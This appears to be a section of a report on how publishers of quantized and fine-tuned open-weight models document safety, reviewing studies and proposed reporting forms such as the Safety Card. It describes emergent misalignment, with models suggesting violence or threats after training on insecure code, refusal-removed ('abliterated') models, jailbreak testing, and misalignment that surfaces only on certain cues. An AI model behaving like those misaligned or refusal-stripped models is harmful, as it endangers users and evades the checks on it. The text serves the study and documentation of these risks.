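The evidence for an exemption is strongest for 8-bit copies of widely used original models, whose refusal rates barely changed in Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests. Llama's higher bias score is still a reason for some caution. The exemption shouldn't extend to copies of models modified to change their behaviour, because the 8-bit version of R1 1776 went back to refusing political questions. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M has a good record so far, but results for other methods vary too much between models for a publisher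 to assume that nothing has changed.

Little of this evidence covers the largest models. The refusal tests by Kadadekar, Kaya, and Kharinaev and colleagues used models with at most about eight billion parameters, while Red Hat's NVFP4 copies include models with over 400 billion. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a finding that larger models behave more consistently after quantization, but Hua and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and found no consistent advantage for larger ones on bias. The same paper notes that most studies of quantization and safety tested mainly in English. Until someone tests a copy's refusals, its publisher can at least state under the recovery table that the figures cover only capability.

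## Fine-tuned models: stated purpose and unmeasured effects

People fine-tune a model to change what it does, and their model cards usually describe the change but seldom mention safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected the Hugging Face records of fine-tunes and adapters made from six original models. For the cards that passed a keyword filter, an LLM judge decided whether the card explicitly documented each of four things: the fine-tuning task, the method, the training dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures.

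Of the 1,253 derivatives collected for Llama 3.2 1B, 521 had cards that passed the filter. The judge found the task stated on 422 of these cards, the method on 436, the dataset on 148 and something about safety on 60. The next table gives the results for all six models as shares of the cards that passed. The last column gives the safety result as a share of all derivatives collected.

| Original model | Task | Method | Dataset | Safety | Safety, all derivatives |
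|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81% | 84% | 28% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85% | 72% | 29% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 86% | 88% | 20% | 16% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 74% | 90% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 90% | 35% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89% | 92% | 50% | 11% | 9% |

Safety is the least documented of the four for every model. It appears on 6% to 16% of the cards that passed the filter, but for only 2% to 11% of all derivatives.

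The lower range is probably closer to the truth. The filter kept cards containing words related to fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora", "alignment" and "refusal". Someone who discusses safety in English would probably use at least one such word, so few of the 732 Llama derivatives the filter dropped are likely to document safety. Cards in other languages are an exception, because an English keyword list could miss them.

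The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, and with only 60 positive results, its mistakes matter. If it wrongly answered yes for one in twenty of the cards that don't document safety, about 24 of the 60 would be errors. Ten of the 521 cards never got a result, partly because the judge ran out of memory.

The safety question is also very broad. In Han and Takahashi's list of safety notes for the models they chose to test, a Llama model with its refusals removed has a "yes" because its card says the refusals are gone, while a Qwen model trained on harmful data has a "no". Not all of the 60 cards therefore report a safety measurement, and the number that do is probably much smaller.

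### Safety notes and measured changes

Han and Takahashi also ran 15 benchmarks on eight derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B, and compared each with the original developer's chat model. These are four of the results, in points, with the signs reversed so that a minus means the derivative did worse:

| Derivative | Safety note | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
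|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content safety | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Llama Vikhr-Instruct | None | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Llama Abliterated | Refusal removal | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Refusal penalties | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

The notes are a poor guide to the results. The Aegis model, trained on a content-safety dataset from NVIDIA, lost 14 points on safety, while the Vikhr model gained six points although it had no safety note. The last model refuses far more harmless requests than the original, which its stated task of calling software tools would not suggest.

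Aegis's 14-point loss may come from comparing it with the wrong original. Its scores resemble those of Meta's base version of Llama 3.2 1B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. If the modifier started from that version, fine-tuning may have improved Aegis's safety.

Meta's base version also distorts the averages, because Han and Takahashi count it as one of the eight Llama derivatives. They report an average loss of 4.8 points in resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, but the loss is only 0.6 points without the base version. The average loss in general ability is a more reliable finding, because excluding the base version only changes it from 9.5 points to 9.0.

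All the models ran with a system prompt that told them to refuse unsafe requests. This may be why the Llama model with refusal removed lost so little, and users who omit the prompt could see quite different results.

### Harmless training data and the Canadian study

Concern about accidental damage dates from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the data are harmless. Researchers have since found that some harmless examples weaken safety far more than others, and have developed ways to identify the most damaging ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe or safer, and that which result a tester finds often depends on how they measure safety.

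In a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Software can check the answers in four of these: GSM8K (arithmetic), ARC (multiple-choice science), BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage) and Science10k (science questions with written reasoning). The fifth, Alpaca, consists of general instructions with no single right answer. The researchers trained every model on every dataset with four adapter settings and saved a version after each of five passes through the data, producing 400 versions.

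Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for using a capability goal to decide which of these versions to test for safety. This means picking the version that is most accurate on the task, as a practitioner would. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common, so a researcher who stopped after one pass could report a loss of safety that users of the finished model would not experience.

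For the safety tests, they put 1,840 harmful prompts from four public collections to the models. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies content, labelled each answer as safe or harmful. These are the shares it labelled harmful for the most accurate version of each model:

| Trained on | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
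| GSM8K | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. Some changes were tiny, such as Qwen3 8B's rise of 0.2 points after training on GSM8K, which is well within one standard error. Three of the four fine-tunes of Qwen3 4B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original, which had the worst rate of any model before fine-tuning.

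The two large increases, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are mostly due to labelling errors. The right answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and the models learned this format so thoroughly that they also responded to harmful prompts with single letters. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Similarly, when a user claimed to have killed a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, the Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on BoolQ responded "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too.

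Incoherent answers made a broken model look dangerous here, whereas they made the invented model B look cautious. Automated judges have to assign every answer to some category, and they differ in how they categorize nonsense.

Judges also disagreed when the answers made sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the Alpaca versions with a second judge, which labels whether an answer complies with the request, not whether it is harmful. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, since a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe information. For Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose overall between the first pass and the fifth, while harmfulness fell. A modifier could truthfully report either trend alone, and readers would form opposite impressions depending on which one they saw.

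The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 prompts in 44 risk categories, but more on 500 clearly harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection.

These results support measuring capability and behaviour together, but accuracy on the training task isn't enough to measure capability. Qwen3 4B's ARC score rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. A model card reporting that score and the 48.7% figure would make the model look more capable and more dangerous, when it had partly lost the ability to answer in sentences. The capability test has to include some free writing, or at least a check that the answers to the safety prompts are coherent.

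Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked coherence with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case the much older GPT-2. If p is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each of the n tokens in an answer, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of ln p)

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. High perplexity indicates text unlike ordinary writing, although a correct answer full of unusual terms could also score high. Someone modifying a model without the software could read 20 of the answers instead, which would have been enough to notice the single letters.

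Reporting safety and accuracy together also shows losses in accuracy that a safety result alone would not reveal. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on Science10k, SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning, reduced harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%.

These findings apply to small models tested in English. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered with further training, so people who modify models can't rely on that recovery.

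### A narrow purpose with a broad effect

Fine-tuning can also have effects that seem unrelated to its purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, and several open-weight models on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites several examples, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity.

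According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause it. It was also absent when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. This suggests that the context of the flawed code matters as well as the flaws, perhaps because an undisclosed flaw implies an intention to harm the user.

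The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each open-weight model on insecure code twice, with different random seeds, and trained a twin on secure code. All the models then completed 240 sentences, three times each. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while its insecure twin described threatening the person with a gun. An LLM judge scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.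 This table shows how much lower the insecure model scored than its twin:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 |

GPT-4o showed the effect again, with a gap of 2.38 points. Schreiber and Goldstein list the seven remaining open-weight models, which have 4 to 120 billion parameters, as unaffected. They conclude that larger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, but they base this on 13 models and an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

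Other researchers have also found weak or unstable effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment could be induced but was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Training on a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but this effect turned out to come largely from a difference in answer length.

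Training on bad answers outside coding can also make a model misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, which is a concern for modifiers because subtle errors are easy to miss in a dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on their sentence test. This is less surprising because some of the sentences concern people's safety.

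Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. They saved versions throughout the single pass over the data and looked for the last one that did not differ significantly from its secure-code twin. In five of the seven affected runs, this version had already learned at least 90% of the task. But as with the claim of parity on the OBLITERATUS card, the test may have been too small to detect a difference. A modifier using this method also has to test for misalignment to know when to stop. But in the Canadian results, safety recovered as training continued, so neither stopping early nor training longer can replace a test of the version that people will download.

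That test is simpler for someone releasing a modified model than for researchers. Schreiber and Goldstein needed secure-code counterparts and repeated runs to find out what causes misalignment and how reliably it does so. Someone publishing a single model only has to compare it with the original, because users will run those particular weights, regardless of what another seed would have produced.

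### What an accurate intent note would have said

Suppose that someone had published the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with an honest intent note. It might have read:

> This is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers in the training data contain security flaws and do not mention them. The purpose is to study a model that writes insecure code. We did not intend to change anything else.

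Every sentence would have been true. A reader would have known not to use the model's code, but would have had no reason to expect malicious answers to questions about money or relationships. The last sentence is the most misleading, because readers can easily take "we did not intend to change anything else" to mean "nothing else changed".

Wang and colleagues attribute the surprise to the difference between the words people use for the training task, such as "producing insecure code", and those they would use for its effect, such as "being generally evil". An intent note describes the task, so even an accurate one can miss the effect.

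A realistic note could be worse, because most people who train on flawed code don't know that it is flawed. They would write that they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 programming answers to improve its Python. That note would be just as honest, and it would also omit the insecure code. An outsider could still find the flaws if the card named the dataset, but the judge found a named dataset on only 148 of the 521 Llama 3.2 1B cards.

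The note would still have been useful once someone noticed the malicious answers. It rules out any other intended change, so readers could tell the malicious answers were unintended. Without it, people might have thought the model had been made malicious on purpose, as some models on Hugging Face are.

### Naming the tests that nobody ran

An intent note can't cover unexpected effects, so the list of unmeasured effects has to. The objection is that nobody can list effects they don't know about. Before 2025, hardly anyone who fine-tuned a model on code would have thought to warn that it might start recommending violence.

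Modifiers need only name the tests they didn't run, which doesn't require predicting the effect. For the insecure-code model, the modifier could have written: "We measured how often the code contains security flaws. We did not test ordinary conversation, truthfulness, discrimination or refusals." Readers would then have known that nobody had checked the model's conversation, even if the modifier had no idea what had gone wrong.

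Writing the list might also have prompted the modifier to run a test. If 6% of answers are misaligned, a modifier who asks 48 ordinary questions once each has about a 95% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer, and could read them all in under an hour. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance falls to about 21%, so the test only works for large effects. Both figures assume that a bad answer to one question doesn't make bad answers to others more or less likely.

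Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. Nobody can name every test they didn't run, and a card that lists everything as untested is no more informative than the general warnings on Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 card. A fixed set of headings would help, and EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, in effect supplies one. It measures eight behaviours: abusive content; hostility to humans; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; other dangerous content; deception; discrimination; invented facts; and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also tracks capability, coherence and refusals. Domingues and colleagues built it for research, not for model cards, but a modifier could mark each heading as tested or untested in a few minutes. Running the full benchmark would take much more work, because it has 3,202 items and requires ten answers to each free-form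 prompt.

Even a heading marked "tested" can mislead. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and compared EMERGE with Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet their average shift on discrimination was 0.18. EMERGE calculates the shift from the rate of bad answers before (r) and after (r′) fine-tuning:

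shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If the original model gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time, a shift of 0.18 would mean that the fine-tuned model gives them about 26% of the time. A modifier who ran the eight questions and wrote "no misalignment found" would have missed this. The wording "no misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions" would be safer, because it describes the test instead of the property the test is supposed to measure.

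This pattern appeared in more than one dataset. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The rate on the eight questions tracks the average size of the change fairly well, so a high rate is a useful warning. But a low rate doesn't show that every behaviour is intact, especially deception, which most often had the largest difference.

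EMERGE is limited by having only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, and by its use of LLM judges to score the answers. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven points on the capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Domingues and colleagues flag any capability loss above five points for this reason.

Unexpected effects may also be more predictable than the objection assumes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fed 822 ordinary user prompts and the training data into models before any fine-tuning, and measured how similar the models' internal activity was on each prompt to their activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts that had been closer to the training data tended to draw more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice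 was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when they changed the format of the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice.

A modifier could use this correlation to decide which untested areas to test first, though a large distance doesn't show that a topic is safe. Someone who trains a model on financial advice, for example, would test other requests for advice before poetry or translation. The prediction is probably rougher than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged their results over groups of up to 20 prompts and highlighted the layer of each model that gave the best match.

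Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that truthfulness also belongs near the top of the list. TruthfulQA scores got worse in 13 of their insecure-code runs, and results on the sentence test got worse in seven. Only five of the 15 runs with either problem had both, so anyone who modifies a model and checks for only one should list the other as untested.

Both the tests and the list would miss some effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which three common remedies reduced misalignment but also made some of it conditional, so that the models misbehaved only when a prompt contained certain cues, some of them harmless. Such a model could pass every test under all eight headings, and its modifier could honestly address this gap only by stating which prompts the tests used.

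The reply therefore only partly answers the objection. A list of tests not run can't warn anyone about a specific hidden effect, but it shows the limits of the modifier's evidence, and the modifier already knows enough to write it. However, such a list makes candid modifiers look worse. Someone who writes "not tested for deception" may lose users to a rival who has tested no more and writes nothing. A form with the same headings for everyone, such as the list of untested areas in the proposed Safety Card, would reduce that disadvantage, because the rival would have to leave a visible blank.

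## The Safety Card and other proposed reporting standards

The Safety Card is a form for recording how an open-weight model behaves, what influenced that behaviour and which tests nobody has run. Chae and colleagues propose it in a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They designed it for models on sites such as Hugging Face, and suggest pairing it with a standard policy on acceptable uses and a revised Apache licence. The Safety Card also has instructions for people who modify models, whereas most other proposed standards mainly address the companies that train the original models.

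### A keyword survey of 500 model cards

To find out what publishers report now, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the paper counts as safety-specific fields. They measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords in 12 categories of risk from a framework by NIST, the American standards agency. A card therefore seems to count as having safety-specific fields if it contains at least one keyword, even if it has no section on safety.

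Many of these keywords are everyday words in model cards. Suppose that a card consists of three sentences:

> This model has strong reasoning capabilities. We trained it on synthetic data. Set up a Python environment before you run it.

The card would match four of the 12 categories without mentioning safety. The word "capabilities" counts towards two, one for information security and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene or abusive content, and "environment" counts towards environmental impact.

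This probably explains why 256 models matched the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only 183 matched the one for bias. It would be surprising if more publishers really discussed nuclear material than bias. The share of cards with useful safety information is therefore probably well below 75%. Han and Takahashi's much lower figures for fine-tuned models, at most 16%, are consistent with this, although their sample must have included many more obscure models.

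Chae and colleagues also found that a model's downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many keywords its card contained (R² < 0.01). They conclude that download volume does not indicate how complete a model's documentation is.

That conclusion is too broad because all 500 models are among the most popular on the site. Nearly all of them have a card, compared with about two thirds of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined, so popular models are probably more likely to have one. Counting such loosely chosen keywords could also hide a real link between downloads and safety documentation.

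The developer predicted a card's contents much better. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Part of this pattern may come from companies reusing their own text. Qwen models account for 96 cards, or 19.2% of the sample, and many of those may share the same paragraphs. Chae and colleagues don't report results for modified models separately, so the survey can't show whether modifiers document safety better or worse than original developers.

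They have two main complaints about the cards. One is that publishers warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested or how the model failed. The other is what they call hidden heritage. Many models learn from text that another model wrote or scored, and users can't tell which behaviours came from that model. MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft trained partly on DeepSeek-R1's answers, is one example.

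### What the Safety Card asks for

The form begins with the model's name, size, access to tools, and intended and discouraged uses. In the heritage section, publishers list the original model and its exact version, any merging, and any other model that wrote or scored training data. Such a model counts as an influence even if nobody copied its weights. Publishers also give the proportion of the training data that came from it, if they know.

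The section on alignment lists the training stages that shaped the model's behaviour, such as training on example answers or on preferences between answers. For each stage, the publisher states whether the feedback came from people or a model. If it came from a model, the publisher names the model and states how much of the feedback people checked.

The longest section covers observed behaviour. In it, the publisher describes how the model responded to direct and paraphrased harmful requests, role-play, conversations that escalate over several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The publisher also states the number of test prompts, the date, and whether people or an LLM judge scored the answers. Tick boxes cover medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm, child safety, bias, and how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

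Safety benchmarks have their own optional section. The next section covers gaps, much like a list of unmeasured effects. It has space for known failures and untested areas, and tick boxes for common unknowns, such as how the model behaves in other languages or when it uses tools. The tick boxes should help publishers who can't think what to write.

The notice to modifiers warns that the results apply only to one exact release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model "must update or replace" the card with new evaluations and say which sections are still valid. They may refer to the original's card but not copy it verbatim. Under this rule, mars2titan could not have re-uploaded the OBLITERATUS card unchanged with the model.

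The form has lines for fine-tuning and merging, but none for quantization or direct weight editing, which are among the most common modifications. Someone who publishes a 4-bit copy would have to mention the precision under the version number or in a free-text box. The alignment section is for listing the safety training a model received, so the publisher of a model edited to remove refusals could fill it in accurately by listing training whose effects the edit had undone.

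### Re-testing when benchmarks are optional

The Safety Card gives somewhat inconsistent instructions for re-testing. Its notice to modifiers recommends re-testing after any fine-tuning, at least by spot-checking the main scenarios, and looking for lost safety even after changes that seem minor. The guidelines at the end of the form require a new set of behavioural results only after "significant modifications", which they don't define. A modifier could reasonably have considered 8-bit quantization insignificant, yet the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 went back to refusing political questions.

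Chae and colleagues also make quantitative safety benchmarks optional, under a principle they call "provenance over benchmarks". They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other systems influenced it. This argument has some merit, since modifiers usually know which model they started from and can easily record it. Unlike a refusal rate, this information doesn't depend on the choice of prompts or judge. It can also help testers decide where to look, since a model trained on another model's answers may share its weaknesses.

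Knowing where a modified model came from isn't enough to predict how it behaves. Schreiber and Goldstein's two Llama 3.1 70B runs on insecure code would have nearly identical heritage sections, but the resulting models behaved differently. The same is true of Kadadekar's quantized copies of a single original model.

The Safety Card includes some numbers. The example entry for the behaviour section is "Refuses 95% of direct requests". Publishers have to run a test to get such a figure, but they can use any prompts they like. This makes the form easier to complete, but if one card reports 95% and another 90%, readers can't tell which model refuses more.

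A modifier could choose any prompts and still produce a useful comparison by running them on both models, but the behaviour section has space only for the new model's results. Publishers can tick a box to say they compared the new model's safety with the base model's, but the only column headed "Comparison" is in the optional benchmark section, along with the line for stating whether the test code and data are available. Modifiers can therefore leave out the information that would be most useful for judging a modification.

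### A completed card for an invented fine-tune

This is a shortened Safety Card for Ledger-8B, a fictional model that answers bookkeeping questions. The model's modifier has filled in every section except the optional one.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and use | Ledger-8B, version 1.0. Chat model with 8 billion parameters and no tools. For bookkeeping questions in English, not for tax or legal advice. |
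| Heritage | We fine-tuned Orrery-8B-Chat, version 2, on 12,000 answers. A larger closed model wrote about 60% of them, and we don't know how it affected refusals. |
| Alignment | Training on example answers only. We added no safety training. |
| Observed behaviour | Compared with base model: yes. Ledger-8B declined 150 of 200 direct harmful requests (75%), according to an LLM judge. We did not test role-play, longer conversations or jailbreaks. |
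| Safety benchmarks (optional) | |
| Gaps | We did not test other languages, bias, medical questions or compressed copies. |
| Notice to modifiers | These results apply only to version 1.0. If you change the model, you must update or replace this card. |

The card is honest, and more informative than many on Hugging Face. But suppose Orrery-8B-Chat had declined 172 of the same 200 requests, or 86%. The 11-point drop is 2.8 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so the fine-tuning very probably made the model less likely to decline such requests. The modifier must have seen both figures to tick the comparison box, but the card contains only the 75%, so a reader could easily assume that the original had declined about as often.

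The card also doesn't show how well Ledger-8B does bookkeeping. Chae and colleagues leave performance benchmarks unrelated to safety out of the Safety Card, presumably because ordinary model cards already cover them. This separation would have made the broken model B from the earlier invented example look better than it was, because the arithmetic score that exposed the damage would be in a different document from its high refusal rate.

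The form also has no field for the purpose of the change. It covers only intended uses, which don't show whether a loss of refusals was deliberate. Adding the purpose of the change, the original model's result beside each new one, and a capability score for both models would fill these gaps. These additions would take only a few lines on a form that already runs to several pages.

### Objections to the Safety Card

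Chae and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposals, beginning with cost. Research on mandatory disclosure has found that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people, while costing money to produce and crowding out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that those notices are for consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable developers. They add that if voluntary reporting is poor, governments may impose more burdensome requirements.

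This is a reasonable defence of the card's usefulness to readers, but the burden falls on the people who write it. Many of them are unaffiliated users who presumably have no budget for testing. Chae and colleagues accept that a form with too many items would defeat its purpose. That argument supports a one-page version for people who modify models, limited to what their changes could have affected.

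Another objection is that publishers have an interest in making their models look good. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that selective reporting becomes harder when the card, the use policy and the licence all have to be consistent. That is unconvincing for test results, because a misreported refusal rate doesn't contradict anything in a licence. OBLITERATUS's claim of zero capability loss could have been published with three consistent documents. An outsider cast doubt on the claim by rerunning the test. Chae and colleagues also recommend outside audits, checks by hosting platforms and community benchmarks, which would help much more. For the same reason, the line on whether test code and data are available shouldn't be optional.

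They also consider safetywashing, where an organisation discloses information or meets formal targets to look safe without becoming safer. They argue that disclosure should concern real safety outcomes instead of a long list of metrics, and say they designed the form accordingly. The fields for a result and a number of prompts support this. But the form also has dozens of tick boxes beside statements such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", which a publisher could tick after trying two prompts. It would be better to let publishers tick a box only if they also describe the test.

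Critics may point out that licensors can rarely detect violations or afford to sue, especially across borders. Chae and colleagues suggest other kinds of pressure. Users could be required to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, communities could report misuse, and platforms could award badges to well-documented models or remove those repeatedly linked to misuse. Badges look the most promising for reporting, because a platform can detect an empty field automatically. It can't detect a false entry that way, though, so a badge for completed forms could reward the safetywashing that Chae and colleagues want to prevent. Removing models for misuse wouldn't affect a modifier who merely fails to publish results.

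Some researchers may worry about extra work and legal uncertainty. Chae and colleagues respond that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that disclosure imposes "minimal burden", and that standard forms make models easier to compare. The burden is minimal for the heritage section, but not for re-testing after any fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues produced 400 fine-tuned versions for a single study, and publishing a set like that would require 400 evaluations. One card for the whole set, with a clear warning that most versions are untested, would be more realistic. Standard forms make results comparable only if the tests are the same, and the Safety Card does not specify which tests to run.

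### Partnership on AI and the role of model adapters

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, tried earlier to divide responsibility between developers and modifiers. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) originally addressed model providers, the organisations that train original models. In 2024, the non-profit expanded it to cover hosting services, application developers and "model adapters". Model adapters include people who fine-tune a model or optimise it for different hardware, so the term covers most of the modifiers discussed here.

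The guidance assigns each safety measure to a primary actor and often to a secondary one, who "should consider, adapt, or support" it. Model adapters are primary actors for only one measure, safety work specific to their own use of the model. They are secondary actors for seven others, including safety evaluations and documentation for downstream users.

Partnership on AI gives adapters one primary responsibility, which includes testing whether the adapted model remains safe and unbiased for its intended use. But it doesn't tell them to publish the results or compare them with the original model's. Testing only the intended use would also miss unexpected effects elsewhere, like those caused by training on insecure code.

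The guidance suggests that hosting services could check whether a model's documentation is complete, possibly before publication. It also mentions drawbacks. Developers often release many versions in quick succession, and a service that approves every model might be seen as a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

### Proposals for original developers

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Bowen and colleagues ask companies that develop the most capable models to test each model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards should refuse nothing. If a company trained the model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so that no such version exists, it should make one for the test. Bowen and colleagues also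 want companies to be required to disclose both results to approved government bodies.

They explain why one test isn't enough with four combinations of results:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, including as open weights |
| No dangerous capabilities | Often complies | May be safe now, but future models need better safeguards |
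| Dangerous capabilities | Refuses reliably | May be safe behind a company's own service, but not as open weights |
| Dangerous capabilities | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The third row shows why a refusal rate means less for an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, which a company can keep in place if it runs the model on its own servers. The test without safeguards therefore estimates what a copy with refusals removed could do. It probably overestimates what many real copies can do, since crude edits often damage the model, but further training could also add abilities that the test didn't reveal.

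When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports, only OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Google had reported tests only with safeguards, and Anthropic only with a "low-refusal" version whose refusal rate it didn't give. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for V3. These reports date from 2024 and don't describe current practice. The paper's design resembles a paired report in which the safeguards are the modification, but it sets no requirements for outside developers who modify a model.

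*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a much shorter form than the Safety Card. The form lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested, then gives one table of capability results and one of safety results. Each row names the ability or risk, the benchmark, the scoring method and the prompting method. The paper doesn't prescribe any benchmarks, so developers report whatever they have run and readers can see what is missing.

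Dhar and colleagues filled in a sample card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes unusually full details of its work. The card has nine capability results, including 61.3 on MMLU and 85.1 on GSM8K, but only one safety result. That result, 80.6, is an average over six datasets, and Dhar and colleagues complain that the developer didn't publish the separate scores. They also had to look in other papers to find out how some benchmarks were scored. Outsiders can't be expected to fill in the card for most other models if it was this difficult for a very open one.

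Dhar and colleagues want the developer to complete the Safety Card at release and update it after each major new version or "significant fine-tuning event". They seem to have in mind a company updating its own model. They argue that whoever trained a model knows it best and can probably afford to test it, but the assumption about money doesn't hold for someone who fine-tunes an adapter on a single graphics card. The format would still suit people who modify models, because it already puts capability and safety together, and adding a column for the original model's scores would make it a paired report. Dhar and colleagues haven't yet tested whether developers would adopt the card or non-experts would find it easy to use.

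In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open ones. They propose a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches and review 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all of the first four approaches, PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them. The report's summary labels these four approaches but doesn't describe them, so it is unclear from the summary which tests developers usually skip.

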